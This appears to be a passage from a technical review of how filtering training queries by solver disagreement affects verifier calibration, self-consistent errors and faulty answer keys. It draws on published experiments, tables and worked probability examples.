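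Filtering probably harms calibration more on very hard queries, where it may cause overconfidence, than on very easy ones, though this is a conjecture. A verifier built on a pretrained language model can check 12 + 9 without any training on sums, and most solutions to very easy queries are right and convincing, so its scores will tend to be high anyway. On queries the solver always fails, a pretrained model has less relevant knowledge to use. The study of fifteen solvers and verifiers also found that strong solvers write wrong solutions that are coherent and hard to fault.

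The gap is smaller with the answer-disagreement filter, which still keeps all-wrong groups whose answers differ.

The gap can also harm ranking when the solver changes. If developers filter with a 7-billion-parameter solver and later use the verifier to choose among a much stronger solver's solutions, many of the problems that the small solver always failed will now produce mixed groups. The verifier then has to rank solutions to a kind of problem that the filter removed from its training.

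### When the probabilities stay correct

As the worked pool showed, the labels within each query keep their natural mix if developers select queries with one set of solutions and train on a fresh set. Whether a query survives then has nothing to do with whether a particular fresh solution is correct, so

P(correct | query, solution, kept) = P(correct | query, solution).

For every query that could pass the filter, the score that minimises cross-entropy or squared error is therefore the same as without the filter. The filter changes only how often the verifier is trained on each kind of query.

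Fresh sampling removes the distortion only if developers keep the new groups that turn out to be uniform. For a query with a pass rate of 0.95, about two-thirds of groups of eight are uniform, and dropping them would bring the distortion back. Neither Montgomery and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues sampled afresh. Montgomery and colleagues use a ranking loss, so the base rate doesn't matter for their method. But Zhang and colleagues first teach their verifier to imitate correct verdicts on filtered solutions, and that stage does depend on the mix of labels.

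The verifier also has to be flexible enough to fit each kind of query separately. A verifier that could only give one number for all queries would learn 56.5% instead of 59% in the worked pool, even with fresh samples. A single linear layer on top of a solver's internal representation is more flexible, but it still has to compromise between queries, and the filter shifts that compromise. A fine-tuned language model with plenty of data should come much closer to fitting each kind separately.

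Even without fresh samples, the distortion can be small. With groups of 64, the odds for a query at p = 0.95 are only 4% too low. With groups of eight and p = 0.8, they are 21% too low, so a true 80% becomes 76%, an error many operators could accept. Neither fresh samples nor larger groups help with queries that the solver always or never solves, so extrapolation to those queries remains a problem.

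Best-of-N selection does not need calibrated scores. The constant c(x) also does not affect pessimistic verification on raw scores, because it raises every answer's average equally.

A weighted vote is more sensitive to the overall level of the scores, which the ranking loss does not fix. Suppose three solutions share an answer and score 0 each, while a fourth has a different answer and scores 2. After applying a sigmoid to each score and adding up the results for each answer, the shared answer wins by 1.5 to 0.88. If training had produced scores 4 points lower, the ranking loss would have been the same, but the lone answer would win by 0.12 to 0.05.

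## What have experiments shown about filtering and calibration?

No published experiment appears to have trained the same verifier on filtered and unfiltered queries and compared the calibration of the two versions. In the closest experiment, Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, trained a solver, the 4-billion-parameter model Gemma 3 4B, to state its confidence in its own answers, first with a filter on the training questions and then without it.

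### Teaching a solver to state its confidence

Before training, the model's stated confidence barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.554. It answered 57.2% of 1,000 trivia questions correctly but gave near-maximum confidence 97.7% of the time. To make training targets, Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 other questions and converted the number of correct answers into a percentage, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Each training example paired the model's most frequent answer with that percentage.

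Following a pre-registered plan, Cacioli kept only the questions whose most frequent answer was correct, to avoid training the model on wrong answers. AUROC fell to 0.509. When Cacioli dropped the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions, AUROC rose to 0.774. The second result is exploratory, since Cacioli designed the run after seeing the first one fail. Training with the targets shuffled among the questions gave an AUROC of 0.501, so the improvement came from the targets and not from practice with the format.

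The filter failed because it left almost only high targets. The table groups the 2,000 questions by how many of their ten answers were correct and shows what a mixed-correctness filter would have done.

| Correct answers out of ten | Questions | Cacioli's filter | Mixed-correctness filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 963 | keeps | drops |
| 1 to 9, most frequent answer right | 144 | keeps | keeps |
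| 1 to 9, most frequent answer wrong | 164 | drops | keeps |
| 0 | 729 | drops | drops |

Of the 1,107 questions that Cacioli's filter kept, 87% had a target confidence of 95%. A model can fit such data well by answering "95%" every time. The trained model gave near-maximum confidence on 98.4% of the test questions.

Cacioli measured discrimination and did not report calibration error, but the published counts allow a rough estimate. If "near-maximum" means 95% or more, the filtered model's average confidence was at least 93%, while its accuracy was 49.6%, so its ECE was at least 0.44. The unfiltered model gave almost only two confidence values. It gave 5% on 494 questions, of which it got 22.3% right, and 95% on 498 questions, of which it got 77.1% right. Its ECE was therefore about 0.18, much lower than the filtered model's, although both confidence values were far too extreme.

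Both versions also got worse at trivia, by 7.6 points with the filter and 7.5 without it, so the training changed the answers as well as the confidence. The experiment used one model and one random seed. Cacioli reports an AUROC gain of 0.168 for the unfiltered run (95% confidence interval 0.132 to 0.203), but the two published AUROC values differ by 0.220, and this discrepancy is unexplained. The direction of the effect seems reliable, but its size is less certain.

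A disagreement filter probably would not cause the same collapse to a single value. The mixed-correctness filter would have removed 84.6% of the questions, but from both extremes, leaving 308 questions with targets from 15% to 90%. A verifier trained on right and wrong labels is even less likely to collapse, because every mixed group contains both. But the 729 questions that the model always got wrong were the main source of low targets, and a disagreement filter drops all of them if it has an answer key. A model trained on the remaining 308 would never have seen a target as low as 5%. Cacioli did not train a model on this subset.

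Undersampling is an older and milder way of thinning out one kind of label. Developers of ordinary classifiers often discard part of the more common class to balance the two. In *Calibrating Probability with Undersampling for Unbalanced Classification*, Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and colleagues (2015) used analysis and experiments to study how this biases a classifier's probabilities. If developers keep every rare case and one in ten common cases, the odds of the rare class rise tenfold, so a true probability of 1% becomes about 9%. *Using Platt’s Scaling for Calibration After Undersampling* describes the uncorrected predictions as "severely biased". This work doesn't show how large the bias would be for a disagreement filter, which multiplies the odds by a different factor for each pass rate.

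### A verifier trained on filtered questions

In *Calibrated Reasoning*, Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025) trained a generative verifier that reads two solutions to the same question and rates each from 0 to 10. Their mathematics data consist of 3,634 pairs of solutions to 628 questions. The questions had already passed a mixed-correctness filter, because the compilers of the source collection had dropped any question that a moderate-sized model always or never answered correctly. Garg and colleagues then sampled new solutions from a different solver, Qwen3-8B.

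They evidently didn't require each pair to contain one right and one wrong solution, because they report the verifier's accuracy separately for held-out pairs with two wrong solutions. They probably kept pairs with two right solutions too. They don't give the proportions, so it is unclear how close the mix of labels was to what Qwen3-8B naturally produces.

The reward asks for something close to a probability. For a rating v, Garg and colleagues compute

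p̂ = 0.1 + 0.08v

and reward the verifier with log p̂ if the solution is correct and log(1 − p̂) if it is wrong. The expected reward is highest when p̂ equals the true probability, so the verifier has no incentive to push every judgment to one end of the scale, as it does with a reward of +1 or −1. The formula does stretch the scale slightly. The best rating for a solution with an 80% chance of being correct is 8.75, and the best rating for anything above 90% is 10. A user who read a 10 as certainty could be overconfident by up to ten percentage points even if training had worked perfectly.

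Before training, Qwen3-8B gave nearly every solution a rating of 10, and about half the solutions were correct whatever the rating. After training, the ratings were more spread out, and the share of correct solutions at each rating was much closer to what perfect calibration would give. Garg and colleagues show this only in a graph, without reporting ECE, and they didn't train a verifier on unfiltered questions for comparison. Still, their result is evidence that a verifier can become reasonably well calibrated when trained on filtered questions.

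Garg and colleagues also used two other filters during training. The verifier rated each pair 16 times, and they dropped the pair if all 16 attempts earned the same reward. This could remove a wrong solution that the verifier always rated 10, although such mistakes ruin calibration. Later, when they added programming problems, the ratings bunched around 5, in what seemed to be hedging. They then removed the hardest problems, but they also doubled the length limit and the batch size and encouraged more varied outputs, so the results don't show which change helped.

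### Same training data, different probabilities

The most detailed measurements on verifiers come from *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), in which Damani, Puri and colleagues aimed to make solvers state their confidence in their own answers more accurately. For comparison, they trained separate 7-billion-parameter discriminative verifiers to predict whether a solver's solutions were correct. They trained one with cross-entropy and another with squared error. Both started from the same language model and learned from the same solver's answers to HotpotQA questions, some of which lacked the paragraphs needed to answer them.

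The table shows the ECE of both verifiers on HotpotQA and on six kinds of question that they had not trained on.

| Test set | Solver's accuracy | ECE, cross-entropy | ECE, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 80.1% | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 38.6% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| CommonsenseQA | 90.8% | 0.18 | 0.42 |
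| TriviaQA | 62.2% | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.4% | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 39.5% | 0.16 | 0.21 |

In theory, squared-error and cross-entropy losses lead to the same probabilities, and the two verifiers were about equally good on HotpotQA. But the squared-error verifier's scores were far too low on GSM8K, and the cross-entropy verifier's scores were far too high on SimpleQA, which is an example of the extrapolation problem. The direction of the errors follows from the solver's accuracy. For example, when 80% of the answers are right, overconfidence alone cannot produce an error of 0.63.

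It doesn't measure the effect of a disagreement filter, though. Damani and colleagues don't describe using one on the HotpotQA data, and the test sets differ from the training set in subject as well as difficulty. A disagreement filter creates a smaller gap, since the queries it keeps usually cover the same subjects as those it discards.

Their mathematics data come closer. They kept only problems that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved no more than 70% of the time, which removes easy problems but not impossible ones. The cross-entropy verifier had an ECE of 0.05 on held-out problems selected in the same way and 0.06 on GSM8K, where the solver was right 90.6% of the time. Removing easy problems from the training set evidently did little harm to calibration on GSM8K's easy problems.

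That result is limited evidence, for several reasons. The source collection, Big-Math, includes GSM8K questions, so the style was familiar. The solve rates also came from a different model than the solutions the verifier learned from, so this selection could not distort the labels as filtering and training on the same samples does. On MATH-500, the error was 0.18. Damani and colleagues did not train a verifier on the unselected problems, and such a verifier might have done better on both test sets.

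### What the reward contributes

The main experiment by Damani and colleagues compares two rewards for a solver that states its confidence. Under the ordinary binary reward, the solver earned 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and its confidence didn't count. The alternative subtracts a Brier term. If y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

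y − (q − y)².

If an answer is correct with probability p, the expected reward is highest when the solver's stated confidence q equals p, and that maximum is p². The solver therefore maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating q = p for that answer.

With the binary reward, the solver answered 63.0% of HotpotQA questions correctly. Its ECE was 0.37, the same as its error rate, and its AUROC was 0.50, as one would expect if its confidence were always 100%. With the Brier term, accuracy was 62.1% and ECE was 0.03. In mathematics, ECE was 0.26 with the binary reward and 0.10 with the Brier term.

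Damani and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration. On HotpotQA, training with the binary reward improved on the untrained model's ECE of 0.53, largely because the solver answered more questions correctly. On the six other test sets, however, the average ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. Adding the Brier term lowered that average to 0.21, which is still a large error.

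The choice of reward also affects whether uniform groups are worth keeping. Suppose a solver gives eight wrong answers to a query, with confidences from 0.2 to 0.9. With the binary reward, all eight get 0, so they give GRPO no training signal. With the Brier term, their rewards range from −0.04 to −0.81, and GRPO can train the solver to be less confident. Uniform groups can therefore be useful training data when the reward depends on confidence, and a developer who filtered them out beforehand would lose that data.

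Even with the Brier term, calibration can depend on what the solver learned beforehand. Wang and colleagues added a stage of supervised confidence training before the reinforcement learning, which lowered ECE from 23.1% to 12.0% on MinervaMath, a fairly hard set of mathematics problems. The extra stage reduced overconfidence on MinervaMath and AIME 2026, and underconfidence on the easier MATH-500.

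### Overconfidence on hard problems

Filtered verifiers might be overconfident on problems that the solver nearly always fails. Verifiers show this overconfidence in practice, but it has other possible causes. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) studied process reward models, which score a solution step by step. They treated each score as the probability that the solver would reach the right answer from that point, and checked it by having the solver finish the solution many times.

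The main model tested was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, with solutions from six solvers. Its expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.10 to 0.28 on MATH500 and from 0.24 to 0.51 on the much harder AIME problems of 2024 and 2025. Depending on the solver, overestimates accounted for 71% to 92% of the Brier score on MATH500 and for 97% to 99% on AIME.

Park and colleagues also show what such errors cost. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then a 99% chance of at least one success takes

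n = log(0.01) / log(1 − p)

attempts, rounded up. A question with p = 0.2 needs 21. They used the verifier's score for p, with a limit of 64 attempts, and on MATH500 it led to an average of 1.04 attempts. The verifier must have put the chance of success at 99% or more for nearly every question. With the weakest solver, accuracy was 22.8%, compared with 47.6% for best-of-64. After Park and colleagues retrained the verifier's output layer on measured success rates, the same procedure took about 41 attempts per question and reached 46.2%. To be fair to the original verifier, it had to give this estimate before the solver had written anything, and its developers built it to judge steps.

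Park and colleagues didn't vary how the verifiers were trained, so none of this overconfidence can be attributed to a disagreement filter. They point out a simpler cause, which is that the chance of success depends on which solver continues the solution, and the verifier doesn't receive that information. So if a filtered verifier is overconfident on hard problems, the filter may not be the cause.

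Acceptance thresholds can fail in the same way. *Certified by Abstention* (2026) applied thresholds chosen on GSM8K to other benchmarks. For the solver OLMo-3-7B, the threshold should have kept errors among accepted solutions to 34%. On ARC-C, where 26% of all solutions were wrong, 22% to 32% of the accepted ones were wrong, depending on the scoring method. On BBH-logic, where 63% of all solutions were wrong, 57% to 62% of the accepted ones were wrong. Accepted solutions there were wrong almost as often as solutions overall, so the scores had lost most of their discrimination as well as their calibration, and correcting for the new base rate would not have been enough.

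Some evidence suggests that training for uncertainty on hard questions need not worsen the probabilities on easy ones. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes probes, small classifiers trained with uncertainty created artificially, either by dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network, or by making the model unlearn material. In every setting tested on ARC-easy, a set of easy questions, such a probe matched or beat the base model, although graphs of confidence against accuracy showed some small losses. Filtering for disagreement does not create uncertainty in this way, so the result is only a reason to doubt that focusing on uncertain cases always worsens the probabilities on easy ones.

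## What is lost when every sample gives the same wrong answer?

A self-consistent error is a wrong answer that the solver repeats in every sample, such as $0.10 for the price of the ball in the bat-and-ball query. Both disagreement filters discard a query with this kind of error, and without an answer key it looks just like an easy query that the solver always gets right.

Groups of samples that all give the same wrong answer make no difference to best-of-N selection, but they matter a great deal when a verifier accepts or rejects a single answer. The solver looks certain and a vote is unanimous, so only the verifier can stop the error, but the filter has removed errors of this kind from its training. Letting the solver try again doesn't help, because it produces no correct solutions for the verifier to accept. If the verifier wrongly accepts one in five of the solver's flawed solutions,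 and its verdicts are independent, a system that resamples until the verifier accepts will return the wrong answer within ten attempts with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

*Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) distinguishes errors that change with the wording of the prompt from errors that persist. Errors that change with the wording hide the model's uncertainty, and measuring that uncertainty can expose them. Persistent errors spread misinformation that the model has learned, often from misconceptions in its training data.

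Excluding queries whose samples all give the same wrong answer matters only for verifiers that learn from absolute labels or from rewards for correct verdicts, since a ranking loss does not use them.

### How many errors the filters discard

On short factual questions, a filter that keeps only questions with both right and wrong sampled answers can discard nearly all of a solver's mistakes. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) collected six answers from Llama 3.1 8B to each of about 24,000 TriviaQA questions. The model was right all six times on 66.0% of the questions and wrong all six times on 30.6%, so the filter would keep only 3.4%. Each kept question can have at most five wrong answers, so the filter would drop at least 91% of all the wrong answers. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, it would drop at least 94%.

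The answers were at most five tokens long, and five of the six were sampled at a low temperature, so they had little room to vary. Long mathematical solutions vary more. In Xin's data, 35% of the smaller solver's groups were mixed.

The answer-disagreement filter would still keep a group with no correct answer if its wrong answers differed. Darshan, A and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, sampled three answers per question from Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, which refine a whole text over many steps. When all three answers were wrong, at least two matched on 59% to 77% of questions for Qwen, depending on the data set, 62% to 67% for Llama, 65% to 77% for LLaDA and only 16% to 30% for Dream.

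These shares are higher than the shares the answer-disagreement filter would drop, because a 2–1 split counts as a match. They also depend on how strictly software compares answers. When Darshan and colleagues required each answer to imply the other, Qwen's share fell to between 23% and 42%.

Post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, may make such errors more common. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that post-training moved thousands of errors into the range where a model assigns its answer a probability of at least 95%. The paper also reports a test in which ten more answers were sampled for each of a set of questions that post-trained models had confidently answered wrong. In 68.4% of cases, the model kept repeating the same invented name or other entity.

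### Self-consistent errors and model size

Larger solvers make fewer mistakes, but a growing share of those mistakes may be self-consistent. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's greedy answer, produced by always choosing the most probable next token, with 15 answers sampled at temperature 0.5. A wrong greedy answer is a self-consistent error if all 16 answers mean the same thing, and an inconsistent error otherwise. Two answers mean the same thing if a language-inference model classifies each as implying the other.

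Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. They used five Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and four Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion. Inconsistent errors fell markedly as the models grew, but self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly.

Large and small models may give unanimous wrong answers to different questions, even if the total number is the same. A larger model might correct some of a smaller model's misconceptions but consistently give one wrong answer to questions where the smaller model was guessing. Whether or not these errors are the same, a disagreement filter would discard a larger share of the larger model's remaining errors.

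The evidence covers factual questions and models from 2024. Darshan and colleagues published their measurements in September 2026, but they too used models of only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the pattern holds in the strongest current models.

### How well detectors catch them

Tan and colleagues also tested whether existing methods can detect self-consistent errors. For each model and data set, they made one collection whose errors were all inconsistent and another whose errors were all self-consistent. Both had the same number of errors and the same number of correct answers. The table shows AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B.

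| Detector | SciQ, inconsistent | SciQ, self-consistent | TriviaQA, inconsistent | TriviaQA, self-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Model's own verdict on its answer | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Probe, trained on the same data set | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Probe, trained on the other data set | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

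Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread. It is poor at detecting self-consistent errors almost by definition, because the sampled answers agree. If all such errors had zero entropy, none could score higher than a correct answer, and AUROC could not exceed 0.5. Across four models and both data sets, AUROC ranged from 0.36 to 0.54.

The fall in the probe's score is more informative because the probe doesn't compare samples and had trained on self-consistent errors with correct labels. It is a small neural network that reads the solver's internal representation of the last token, much like the verifier of Bondarenko and colleagues. Its AUROC on SciQ was 0.79 for self-consistent errors, against 0.92 for inconsistent errors. Putting the discarded groups back into a verifier's training set would therefore probably not make self-consistent errors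 as easy to detect as inconsistent ones.

Darshan and colleagues deal more directly with the circularity of using agreement both to define a group of errors and to detect it. With an agreement-based detector, AUROC was 0.34–0.55 on repeated errors and 0.80–0.96 on varied ones. They then kept the same groups but switched to detectors that measured how much the full responses varied in wording or meaning. The AUROC gap between the two groups shrank from 0.35–0.46 to 0.08–0.29, but it remained in all 12 combinations of model and data set.

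For the two diffusion models, another detector was trained on the steps by which the model produced a single answer, without information from the other samples. It reached 0.60 to 0.79 on repeated errors and did better on varied errors in all six comparisons, with statistically significant differences in four. Repeated errors are therefore harder to detect, but the steps behind a single answer still carry some sign of them.

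Another possible sign of error is sensitivity to noise. In *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026) kept only questions that a model answered consistently in five samples. They added random noise to the model's numerical representation of each question and measured how much the gradient of the loss changed, on the theory that memorised errors are less stable than well-supported facts. This gave an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.78 on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, compared with 0.58 to 0.71 for semantic entropy. The method needs access to the model's parameters, and Liew and colleagues acknowledge that it may also flag rare facts that the model has memorised correctly.

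### Training on one kind of error and testing on the other

A verifier trained on filtered data learns mainly from errors on queries whose samples disagree, but later has to judge errors that every sample repeats. Tan and colleagues did not test the effect of this difference. Even when they trained a probe on one data set and tested it on the other, both sets contained the same kind of error.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, ran a similar test but divided the errors differently. They asked Llama 3 8B for facts about people, such as a parent's name or a date of birth, and then blocked the model's attention to the person's name. They called an error *associated* if this changed the model's prediction more than it did for the average correct answer, because the model had relied on something it had learned about that person. A typical example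 would be answering that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. They called the other errors *unassociated*.

They then fine-tuned the model to refuse 1,000 questions on which it made unassociated errors, while still answering 1,000 questions that it got right. On new questions, it refused 82% of those with unassociated errors but only 28% of those with associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it refused of those it had answered correctly. If a filtered verifier behaved the same way, it would accept self-consistent errors about as readily as correct solutions.

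The comparison is loose because associated errors aren't the same thing as self-consistent errors, and because Cheang and colleagues trained a solver to refuse questions rather than a verifier to judge answers. Associated errors do tend to be more repeatable, since a detector based on consistency had an AUROC of 0.62 on them and 0.84 on unassociated errors.

Their reverse experiment gives less reason to blame the choice of training data. A model trained to refuse questions with associated errors refused only 33% of new ones, five percentage points more than the model trained on unassociated errors. Including associated errors can also make unassociated ones harder to detect. When Cheang and colleagues trained probes on a mixture of both kinds, keeping the total at 1,000 errors, AUROC on unassociated errors fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8, perhaps partly because the probes had fewer unassociated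 examples to learn from.

Simhi and colleagues had somewhat more success with confident errors on questions that the model had answered correctly six times out of six with a different prompt. Raising these errors to 65% of a probe's training examples improved its handling of them, and the probe outperformed existing methods by 1% to 5%.

Leaving out queries whose samples all give the same wrong answer may harm a verifier less in mathematics than in factual recall. A solver that always divides by zero on one query may do so only sometimes on another, so a verifier could learn to recognise the mistake from the second query, where the solutions disagree. But knowing one person's birthplace is little help in checking another's. The experiments on self-consistent errors all used short-answer questions, most of them factual, so they may overstate how much a mathematics verifier loses.

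### Whether different models make the same mistakes

A separate verifier can catch a self-consistent error if it isn't prone to the same error as the solver. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

They used this difference to build a cross-model probe. A second language model reads the solver's answer, a second probe reads that model's internal representation, and the final score is a weighted average of the two probes' scores. AUROC on self-consistent errors improved for all four solvers on both data sets, by 0.01 to 0.08 when the training and test questions came from the same data set. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, it rose from 0.79 to 0.87.

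How much a second model helped depended on the model. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, the solver's probe scored 0.825. Adding a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised this to 0.845, even though its probe alone was slightly worse than the solver's. Adding Llama 3.1 70B instead raised it to 0.879. The probes' training data included self-consistent errors, so these gains don't show how well a verifier trained on filtered data would do.

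Other studies find far more overlap between models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, HELM (71 models) and Hugging Face (349 models). *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) measures how often the models that fail a question choose the same wrong option.

| Study | Questions counted | What counts as a match | Result |
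|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Those on which Qwen2.5-14B makes a self-consistent error | Llama 3.1 70B consistently makes the same error | 9.6% |
| Kim and colleagues, HELM | Those that both models get wrong | Same wrong option | 60%, against 33% by chance |
| Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face | Those that both models get wrong | Same wrong option | 42.3%, against 12.7% by chance |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | Those that models get wrong | Same wrong option | 87% |

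The results are compatible because the percentages have different denominators. Suppose solver A makes a self-consistent error on 100 questions. Model B gets 70 of them right and 30 wrong. It chooses A's wrong answer on 18 of those 30, and on 10 of those 18 it gives that answer in every sample. Tan and colleagues' measure is then 10 out of 100, or 10%, while Kim and colleagues' is 18 out of 30, or 60%. Multiple-choice questions also raise the overlap by limiting the possible wrong answers.

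For a verifier that has to catch A's errors, all 100 questions matter, including those that B gets right. The measure Tan and colleagues use is closer to this, but it is probably too optimistic, because a verifier that shares a misconception only some of the time can still accept the wrong answer. Also, Llama 3.1 70B is five times the size of the solver it was checking, while many verifiers are no larger than the solver.

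When one model repeats a wrong answer, a second model may also get the question wrong but give varied answers. In Darshan and colleagues' data, LLaDA repeated a wrong answer on 275 questions. On those questions, Dream gave varied wrong answers on 181, a repeated wrong answer on 67, and at least one correct answer on 27. Adding Dream's answers would therefore usually get these questions past an answer-disagreement filter, but rarely past a mixed-correctness filter.

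More capable models tend to make more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found this even after accounting for shared developers and, where known, shared architectures. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same pattern across 130 models with a measure that covers all questions, including those the models get right. It is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

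where chance agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would reach. For example, two models that are each right on 70% of four-option questions would agree by chance on 0.7² + 0.3²/3, or 52%, of them. If they actually agreed on 76%, κ would be 0.5. The full measure uses the probability that each model assigns to each option, so it also registers differences in confidence.

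A generative verifier that checks a solution by solving the problem itself will tend to accept a wrong answer if it makes the same mistake as the solver. Goel and colleagues had nine general-purpose models judge free-text answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% versus 41%). All nine judges gave higher scores to answers from models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy, with partial correlations from 0.35 to 0.65.

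Using many verifiers may help. In *Weaver*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen combine more than 30, and argue that many weak verifiers rarely agree confidently on the same wrong answer. Individually, the verifiers were 43% to 62% accurate at picking the best of several responses to GPQA questions. Their choice was right 91% of the time when at least 20 of them agreed, and 48% of the time when they split evenly.

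Agreement among these verifiers is clearly informative, but the remaining 9% is more than independent errors would produce. If 30 verifiers were each right half the time and otherwise chose at random among three wrong answers, 20 of them would almost never choose the same wrong one. The experiment also measures how verifiers choose among candidates. When every candidate has the same wrong answer, the verifiers necessarily agree on it, so their agreement doesn't show whether they would have rejected it.

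Weaver, the method described in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026), can also turn its verifiers' votes into a probability that a response is correct. It assumes that the votes are independent among correct responses and among incorrect ones. Suppose each verifier accepts 80% of correct responses and 40% of incorrect ones. One acceptance doubles the odds that a response is correct, so 20 acceptances multiply them by about a million if the votes are independent. If all 20 verifiers make the same mistakes and always vote the same way, the odds should only double.

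## Which retained queries are faulty rather than hard?

Solutions to an easy query can disagree because the question, the answer key or the answer checker is faulty. The answer checker is the software that compares final answers with the key. Many papers call it a rule-based verifier, but it is not a trained model. A disagreement filter cannot distinguish these faulty queries from hard ones, so it often keeps them along with their wrong labels.

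The checker in these toy examples compares answers as exact text.

| Fault | Query and key | Four sampled answers | Answer-disagreement filter | Mixed-correctness filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | 6 ÷ 2(1 + 2) (9) | 9, 9, 1, 1 | keeps | keeps |
| Equivalent answers | Chance that a fair coin lands heads (1/2) | 1/2, 1/2, 0.5, 0.5 | keeps | keeps |
| Cut-off output | Sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 (5,050) | 5,050; 5,050; 5,050; none | keeps only if a missing answer counts as different | keeps |
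| Flawed reasoning | Simplify 16/64 (1/4) | 1/4 four times, once by crossing out both 6s | drops | drops |
| Wrong key | 12 + 9 (22) | 21, 21, 21, 21 | drops | drops |

The first query has two defensible answers, depending on whether 2(1 + 2) counts as a single unit. The key allows only one, so a verifier learns to mark the other wrong. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) discarded a real question of this kind from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions for AI models. The question is about metal fatigue, and answering it requires a maximum number of load cycles. The key assumes ten million, but one million is equally standard.

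In the coin example, all four solutions are right, but the checker marks two of them wrong. If all four had ended in 0.5, the checker would have rejected all of them, and both filters would have dropped the query.

The cut-off solution hit its token limit. Labelling it "incorrect" is fair if users need an answer, but the reasoning up to that point may be sound, and a verifier can learn to spot unfinished text without checking any mathematics. Missing answers can make up a large part of a strong model's failures. In *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, five models lost 231 answer points over 11,250 responses, and 71 of those points were lost on responses with no readable final answer.

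Flawed reasoning behind a right answer doesn't cause disagreement by itself, so both filters drop the unanimous 16/64 group. But if one of the other solutions had wrongly ended in 1/3, both filters would have kept the group, and the solution that crossed out the 6s would have counted as correct.

### Checkers that reject right answers

Answer checkers rarely accept a wrong answer, but they often reject a right one. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested three of them on questions with varied answer formats. At least 98% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they accepted only 35% to 58% of the correct answers. Checkers do better on mathematics, where *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such errors, reports that they accept 86% to 93% of correct answers on average. *TinyV* (2025) examined 226,000 mathematics responses that a checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were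 correct.

These errors can bring easy queries into a filtered training set. Suppose the solver answers a query correctly every time and the checker independently rejects each right answer with probability 0.1. The mixed-correctness filter would drop every group if the checker were perfect, but with this checker it keeps a group of eight solutions with probability 1 − 0.9⁸ − 0.1⁸, or 57%. On average, 82% of the solutions in the retained groups are labeled correct, although all of them are correct, so a verifier trained on them with cross-entropy would be underconfident.

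Independence is unlikely, though. Solutions to the same query tend to write the answer in the same form, so a checker that rejects one will often reject the others. Xin set out to measure this clustering in the 24,998 groups of eight described earlier, and estimated a within-group error correlation of 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.56). By the standard formula, eight verdicts with that correlation carry as much information as

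8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7

independent ones. The correlation was close to zero for answers with units attached, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots.

The filter keeps fewer all-correct groups when the checker's errors cluster by query. If the checker still rejects 10% of right answers on average, but its rejection rate varies between queries along a Beta curve that gives a correlation of 0.53, only 21% of all-correct groups look mixed, down from 57% without clustering. Those groups average about three wrong labels each, up from 1.4, so the total number of wrong labels the filter keeps falls by only about a fifth. With perfect clustering, the checker would accept or reject each group entirely, and the filter would remove every all-correct group.

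The 0.53 figure probably overstates how much the checker's mistakes cluster. Xin computed it from the checker's verdicts against the answer key, without using the human labels collected for part of the data, and warns that it may reflect how hard the prompts are. Difficulty alone could produce a number this large. If pass rates follow the Beta(m, 1 − m) curve mentioned earlier, right-or-wrong outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.5, even with a perfect checker.

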